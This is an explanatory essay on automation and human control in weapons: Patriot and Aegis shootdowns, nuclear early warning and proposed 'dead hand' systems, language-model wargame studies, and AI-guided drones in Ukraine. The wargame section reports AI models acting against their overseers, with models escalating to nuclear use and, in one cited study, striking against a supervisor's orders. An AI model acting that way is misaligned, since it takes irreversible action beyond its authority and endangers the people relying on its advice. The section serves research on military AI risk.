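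For his book *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre watched a Navy team demonstrate the Aegis modes in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, nothing could fire until an officer turned a key to restore power to the launch circuit, and the officer turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Using the key this way kept the crew in the loop, although the software alone would have put them on the loop.

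An Aegis captain also decides what the automatic modes will shoot at. Officers write and test the rules before a deployment, and can let the computer fire at cruise missiles while keeping aircraft under manual control. Patriot crews in 2003 had a few modes, with rules that engineers had written years earlier. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Before Patriot entered service, Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, advised against using the automatic mode on conventional aircraft.

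### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's main job in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shootdown. In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically,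 and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. (Australia's The Cove gives the time from the classification to the aircraft's destruction as three minutes, which would include the missile's flight.) They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The British inquiry blamed many factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they should have been based on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had no codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about the surrounding air traffic. Their training taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would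 probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by ordering Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before a launch. This precaution failed on 2 April, when Patriot's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from another Patriot radar nearby. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. Two interceptors flew towards the false target, switched on their own seekers and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. They killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. White's IFF was working, and Patriot's radar had correctly shown the jet as an aircraft.

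The Defense Science Board named three main shortcomings. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not have a common picture of the sky. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but it engaged nine missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board wanted operators to have more control.

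That ratio affects what share of the computer's alarms are false. Suppose the computer misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If the enemy fired 900 missiles instead of nine, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be wrong. A crew would therefore have good reason to trust the software in a mass attack, but not over Iraq.

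More human control also had a drawback. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas the units were guarding.

### The Vincennes, 1988

An Aegis crew had made a different kind of mistake fifteen years earlier. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard.

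The official investigators compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The radar had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed steadily along its assigned route, transmitting a civilian code. But early in the flight an operator had picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment kept interrogating the area around the airport unless someone adjusted it by hand. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but the crew continued to identify it as an F-14.

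The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off. Then a sailor began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although the console at that station would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Rogers was watching the gunboats on another display and had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

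General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a threat disregard data that do not fit. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because even a climbing fighter could have attacked from that range. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. Both accepted Rogers's decision as reasonable given what he had been told.

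### Why supervising a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described part of the problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people whatever they could not automate, which is often the hardest part. The operator has to notice when the machine goes wrong, but people cannot watch a screen closely for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. The operator then has to take over with skills that have faded from lack of practice, and without the feel for the situation that comes from having been in control. And if the computer was installed because it weighs more information faster than a person can, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, only judge whether they look reasonable.

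The more reliable the automation, the more training its supervisors need for the rare failure. But after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley (2007) adds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already exposed the misclassification problem, but the warning never reached operator training. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

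Bainbridge's argument fits Patriot much better than the Vincennes, whose crew were too busy to be bored. They were fighting a gun battle with a jammed gun while the ship heeled over in a high-speed turn. They also failed to trust accurate data. The Patriot crews' mistake was to trust bad data, an example of the automation bias that researchers have measured in controlled experiments.

### Would more automation have saved anyone?

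Scharre thinks automation might have helped aboard the Vincennes, because a computer would not have been overwhelmed and, with well-written rules, should not have fired on an airliner transmitting a civilian code. Work makes a similar case for software that combines and sorts the data. But a computer follows the rules people give it, and American guidance in the Gulf at the time treated every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An automatic mode built on that assumption could have fired too. Crowe made the more modest recommendation that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That would have left the decision with the captain and made the crucial error harder to miss.

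More automation would not have saved the Tornado. The computer made the original mistake, and without an operator it would have fired anyway, perhaps sooner. A slower decision or a better-informed operator might have saved the crew. The three shootdowns are therefore evidence that a human veto is not enough, but not that it is useless. They also don't establish whether fewer people are killed by mistake with a veto or without one, because nobody knows how many wrong shots operators prevented by hesitating.

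The Navy's later record is the best evidence that training and strict control can make a powerful automatic system safer. Scharre reported that Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another disaster like the Vincennes shootdown. But in December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Keeping a person involved did little to ensure accountability in these cases. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready", which Hawley thought was unfair. Scharre writes that investigators found nobody at fault in either Patriot shootdown. After the Vincennes inquiry, the defense secretary directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn, according to the Department of Defense file.

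People also disagree about what decades of automatic air defence imply for other weapons. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, concludes that their use has gradually eroded human control and set a bad precedent. Scharre objects when people cite Aegis, which has had an automatic mode for years, as a reason not to worry about autonomous weapons. In an interview published as the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he says the real comparison would be to switch a ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everybody get off. His objection seems right, because Patriot and Aegis crews can retake control within seconds, which is not possible with a drone that has flown out of radio range.

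### Drone swarms and hypersonic missiles

Drones are often slow enough for a person to consider each one, but one operator cannot keep up with a large swarm. A drone seen 5 kilometres away and flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to arrive. An operator who needs ten seconds per target can approve only ten shots in that time, so a swarm of 50 would need five operators. A commander could instead authorise the system to shoot at everything in one sector for two minutes. Giving that authorisation takes no longer for a large swarm than for a small one, but during those two minutes the sector has to stay clear of anything the system should not shoot.

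Hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, can again leave too little time for a person to decide. With the allowances used in the table, a missile travelling at 1,700 metres a second and first detected 25 kilometres away could not be stopped even if the decision took no time. To leave ten seconds for deciding and launching, the radar would have to detect it about 51 kilometres away. Many hypersonic weapons fly high enough for radars to detect them farther away than that. Ballistic missiles have long been as fast, but the newer weapons can also manoeuvre, which makes it harder to predict where to intercept them.

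In the United States, drones now also put pressure on the officials who approve defences against them. A September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought to speed up safety reviews and other approvals for counter-drone equipment, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. In a version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo followed a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. It does not remove the operator from the firing decision, but faster reviews leave less time to find and fix faults like Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles,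 which testers found before the war and the Army left uncorrected.

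## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

Patriot and Aegis crews have seconds to decide whether to shoot at one aircraft. A president warned of a nuclear attack has minutes, but the decision could kill millions of people, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back. Even so, some strategists want to automate part of the decision. They worry that warning will come too late, or that the first warheads will kill the leaders or cut their communications. An enemy that expects this may believe it can attack without retaliation.

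Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15, according to Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They quote an engineer at the research organisation RAND who says a hypersonic cruise missile may leave six minutes between launch and impact. If sensors and staff need five minutes to confirm an attack, and the armed forces need another five to receive and carry out an order, the president has 20 minutes to decide about the land-based missile, five about the submarine's missile, and none about the cruise missile.

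A government that fears losing its leaders can plan to launch before the enemy's warheads land, but it must then trust its warning sensors completely. It can instead arrange for retaliation to follow even if its leaders die. The second plan provides the best argument for automation, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

### Perimeter

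The Soviet Union put such a system, called Perimeter but better known in the West as Dead Hand, into service in January 1985. Once the leadership activates it in a crisis, the system monitors its links with the high command and checks sensors for the light, shock waves, pressure and radioactivity of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detect an attack and the high command has gone silent, rockets take off carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The United States also once kept missiles with transmitters, but only as a backup for sending orders that people had given.

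Accounts differ on whether anyone has to act between the detection of an attack and the launch of the command rockets. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system in which lost contact leads to a launch, and doesn't mention a crew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls Perimeter "semiautomated". An article on AI in nuclear command in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy website, says it was "not as ominous as it sounds". Former Soviet officers have described a small duty crew in a deep bunker who had to send the final order.

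If those officers are right, Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, but one who could check very little. The crew would have lost contact with Moscow, their instruments would show nuclear explosions, and their orders would tell them what to do next. If the automatic version is right, human judgment ends when someone switches the system on. The question still matters because Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that the system is working and that Russia has improved it.

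Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on a false alarm, since its leaders could wait to see whether an attack was real without losing the ability to retaliate. It was much less useful as a deterrent, because the Soviet government kept it secret.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, which were designed to detect the heat of missile exhaust. Their computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command. He could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with the warning.

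Petrov judged the alarm to be false, though he said afterwards that he had never been certain. In later interviews he explained that he had learned to expect an enormous American first strike, so five missiles made no sense. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was so new. Ground radars could confirm the launch only once the missiles had risen above the horizon, so he had to wait for the radar data, which showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits, and the software had misidentified it as missile exhaust.

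Petrov knew something about war that the software's designers had left out, and he used it under great pressure. Advocates of human control hope a person will do this. But the designers could have written his rule about small attacks into the software, and the rule is not always right. Following it would mean dismissing the kind of attack that worries Lowther and McGiffin, a few missiles aimed at command posts and communications.

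A hypothetical example shows why his suspicion was reasonable. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack that month to one in ten, about 92 per cent of the month's alarms would be real, even though the sensors were no better. A person who follows the news can adjust for this, but will also find a false alarm much easier to believe during a crisis.

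A second type of sensor can also catch many false alarms. If ground radar wrongly confirms only one satellite false alarm in a thousand, an alarm from both is about 91 per cent likely to be real, even in peacetime. The United States already requires this kind of check, using infrared satellites and radar. Petrov's decision to wait for the radars was perhaps as important as his reasoning about the five missiles.

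One success is weak evidence of how often people get such decisions right. Even ten correct rejections of serious false alarms in a row would not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that officers get about one in four wrong. The historical record is also biased, because a mistake that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) raises the same problem about the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which may look strong only because every crisis so far has ended without their use.

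People have also made matters worse. Less than four weeks before Petrov's decision, a Soviet fighter pilot acting on orders shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) recounts that analysts did not connect the two until January 1963. Meanwhile, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that it held nuclear warheads. Software that matched the photographs could have made the crisis safer without being involved in launch decisions.

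### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed in 2019 that the United States consider automating its response to an attack. They first set out three other options: building forces that would survive a first strike, striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or placing missiles close to enemies so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order the launch. They acknowledged that this would go further than Perimeter, since the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

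Their 2024 version gives the president a larger role. Soon after taking office, the president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In "manual" mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response chosen earlier for the most similar scenario. In "automatic" mode, it would carry out that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy about it. The outputs of several differently designed algorithms would have to match at each stage, and a person would step in if they did not.

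The manual mode addresses a real weakness. Lowther and McGiffin note that a president may have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and decide, all while being rushed to safety, and that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. A choice made calmly in peacetime could well be better than one made in those minutes. The automatic mode is much harder to defend, because a president who chose the responses years before has exercised judgment but has no control over whether the system has recognised the attack correctly.

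O'Brien, a weapons analyst and US Army reservist, disputes that warning times have shrunk as much as the proposal assumes. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but not a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast do endanger Washington, but they did so during the Cold War too. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, whatever happens to Washington.

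He also expects the data to be worst when it matters most. An enemy would have good reason to feed false signals to American sensors before a war, and the early fighting would probably destroy some of the satellites and communications links. This problem doesn't arise in Go, which Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned as an AI success, because a Go program always has the exact position of every stone. Cheaper remedies include mobile command posts, an aircraft for the president that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters, which Britain already uses, telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is gone. They make retaliation more certain while leaving a person to carry it out.

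Requiring several algorithms to agree would prevent fewer false alarms than it seems, because their errors may be related. If each of three algorithms wrongly confirms one false signal in a hundred, and their errors are unrelated, all three will wrongly confirm only one in a million. But if all three use the same satellite data, they could all misclassify the same patch of sunlit cloud as a missile, and the second and third would add little protection. Using different sensors would help more than using different software.

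To be worth using, the automatic mode would have to prevent more wars than it started. If leaving it on for a month-long crisis carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistaken launch, it would have to lower the chance of a real attack by more than that. This is unlikely for a country whose submarines already make retaliation almost certain. It might be true for a country whose whole arsenal and leadership could be destroyed at once, which is roughly what the Soviet Union feared when it built Perimeter.

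### Language models in war games

Few people propose letting a language model launch nuclear weapons, but staff officers might ask one for advice. Since 2024, researchers have put models in simulated crises to see what advice they might give.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral setting and after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to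 Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same paper reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who played out a US–China crisis near Taiwan in a wargame, in 48 teams. Language models simulated teams playing the same game. In the first of two moves, players set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players' options did not include nuclear weapons.

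GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically, but the models also more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The president's instructions prioritized American lives, then protecting the ships, then avoiding escalation. Adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

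Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, centred the game on nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

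At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the disputed area, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, someone threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one, although the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so other details may have contributed.

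The rules encouraged escalation because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne also included random accidents, which made a nuclear-level move up to three steps more severe but never milder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, points out that these accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move both times, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

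Two studies from August 2026 tested somewhat newer sets of models, though neither reran Payne's game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, the company that promotes "agentic warfare". In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models chose to threaten to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

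In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the models were told that the leaders expected to win. Five of the nine launched in most runs, even when their side was already certain to win.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the test.

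| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Moves against a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with a final turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | One last move against a defenceless opponent | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

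A game of many turns offers more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But they differ too much for anyone to quote one of them as the model's general tendency to start a nuclear war.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model launches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs when its side was already winning, but in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. With the same English question, the rate was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. A military user could easily give such an instruction without expecting it to affect a recommendation about nuclear weapons.

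Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with far less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

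The games are also a poor guide to how often a model advising a real headquarters would recommend escalation. A headquarters would not normally tell the model that the only aim was to win by the final turn, and it would probably add its own documents and instructions. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the studies.

The inconsistency is more relevant to real advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a question, an officer who asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then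 present the answer as independent support.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment together in 2022, at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspections or penalties. Human control of military AI came up again in Donald Trump's talks with Xi in 2026.

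The US Congress also declared, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system. Congress returned to the issue in its 2027 defence bill.

These promises are worth having because they rule out a fully automatic launch, and countries that don't want one give up little by making them. Like limits on autonomous weapons, they would be hard to verify. They also mostly cover the last step. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* reports that automation is already part of many American warning systems, including the radars that detect launches, and describes proposals for software to assess an enemy's intentions. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review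 went further than most promises by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But that still allows AI to produce the information, as long as a person handles it before it reaches the president.

The manual mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would satisfy a promise of human control that covers only the launch decision. Software would identify the attack and recommend a response, and the president would have a few minutes to decide whether to order it. If the software had mistaken sunlight for five missiles, the president would need someone like Petrov to provide a reason to doubt it. A promise that also covered warning could require a different type of sensor to confirm the attack before any software recommends a response.

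## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without their pilot

In Ukraine, jamming pushes people out of the loop more than a shortage of time does. Both armies attack with small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs one radio link for the video and another to send commands. If either link fails too early, the pilot can no longer steer and the drone will probably miss.

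The radio links between drone and pilot tend to fail close to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews and covers the war up to 2024, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is 250 metres from it, the jamming is 1,600 times as strong as the pilot's commands when it reaches the drone. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the links hold, the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

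Pilots can also avoid jamming without autonomy by using a drone that unwinds a fibre-optic cable behind it. The cable can't be jammed, so the pilot stays in control until impact. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that such drones would probably become more common. But a cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

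### From lock to impact

*Terminal guidance* is software that flies the last part of an attack. CSIS describes two Ukrainian versions, the widely used VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law. An attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area by hand. If jamming interrupts the signal on the way, the VGI-9 has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
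2. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks on to it. With The Fourth Law's module, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target.
3. The software follows the target as it moves. One algorithm tracks it, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline.
4. The drone comes within range of the target's jammer. Until then, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge it towards a weak spot in the armour. After that the pilot can do nothing, but the drone has everything it needs on board.
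5. The drone hits the target, though not necessarily the exact point the pilot wanted. That is good enough to disable a tank but may not destroy it.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of The Fourth Law's current drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself. A demonstration for a reporter is weak evidence of reliability in combat. However, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russia, in which a Ukrainian drone kept its lock and continued flying after losing its signal.

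A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the jammer has a range of 250 metres, the pilot is on the loop for the first ten seconds, provided the controls allow the pilot to break off the attack, and out of the loop for the last ten.

### How much does the guidance help?

Published hit rates come from officials, operators and manufacturers rather than controlled tests. The table combines CSIS's figures with two others. A Ukrainian official gave one to Reuters in 2024, and GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reported it. The other comes from UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026.

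| Subject | Figure | Source | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of small FPV drones flown by hand | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for the best pilots | Frontline operators, to CSIS | Operators' own estimates |
| Hit rate of drones flown by hand under jamming, 2024 | 30–50% | Unnamed official, in GZERO Media | No count of flights |
| Hit rate with autonomous navigation | 70–80%, against 10–20% without | CSIS | No count of flights, and a hit need not be precise |
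| Success rate of AI-assisted interceptor drones, 2026 | Up to 95% | UNITED24 Media | Best case, and only against airborne targets |
| Price of a guidance module | $50–100 | The Fourth Law, to CSIS | Maker's figure, without the drone |
| AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 | 10,000, out of nearly 2 million drones | CSIS | Purchases, not drones in use |

Guidance multiplies the hit rate of attack drones by 1.4 to 8, depending on which of these figures one compares. The true gain is hard to know because crews may save guided drones for their best pilots or for large, easy targets. The pilot from the 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting, which he called "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. CSIS, however, reports that the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

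Even a small rise in the hit rate would justify the module's price. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a good pilot hits the target with 40 per cent of them, so each hit costs $1,250. A $100 module breaks even if it raises the hit rate to 48 per cent. At 75 per cent, each hit costs $800. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day, so an army short of pilots also saves on training.

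The figures for 2026 mostly measure how widely the technology has spread rather than how accurate it is. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis. According to Trench Art, a website that covers the war, terminal guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range "middle strike" drones in 2026. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's announcement in May that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled between February and April. That count does not separate drones with AI from those without it. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* reports that dozens of companies are now developing the technology for interceptors.

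### Following, finding and deciding

An attack involves three tasks that software can take over separately, though people often call all of these drones autonomous whichever tasks their software does. *Following* means staying on a target that a person has chosen. *Finding* means picking a target within an area. *Deciding* means judging whether to attack that target at that moment or hold fire. The Lupynis can follow a target, but its pilot has to find the target and decide whether to attack it.

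In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, the software could identify and prioritise targets and keep the drones flying if the radio link failed, but operators still selected the final targets on their screens.

Ukrainian military intelligence says that a Russian drone, the V2U, goes further and can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Its computer uses a Jetson Orin, a module that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robots. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the camera and computer can compare the ground below with images loaded before the flight. They could also run software that recognises Ukrainian forces,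 though this depends on how well the Russians have trained it. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) calls the drone a significant step "if these reports are true". The parts establish that the V2U could find its own targets, but not that it has done so.

The argument that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous in Libya also leaves open whether anybody had selected its targets before the data link ended. The drones reportedly attacked without a link, but a Lupynis also has none in its last seconds, and a person has chosen its target. The manufacturer's denial doesn't settle the question either, because it describes how customers are meant to use the weapon.

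There is better evidence about a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage, but no antennas for an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so they could read the code listing the kinds of target it was supposed to recognise. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to a petrol station and left it to pick a target there, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the newspaper showed wreckage from similar drones but not from the one that killed the civilians.

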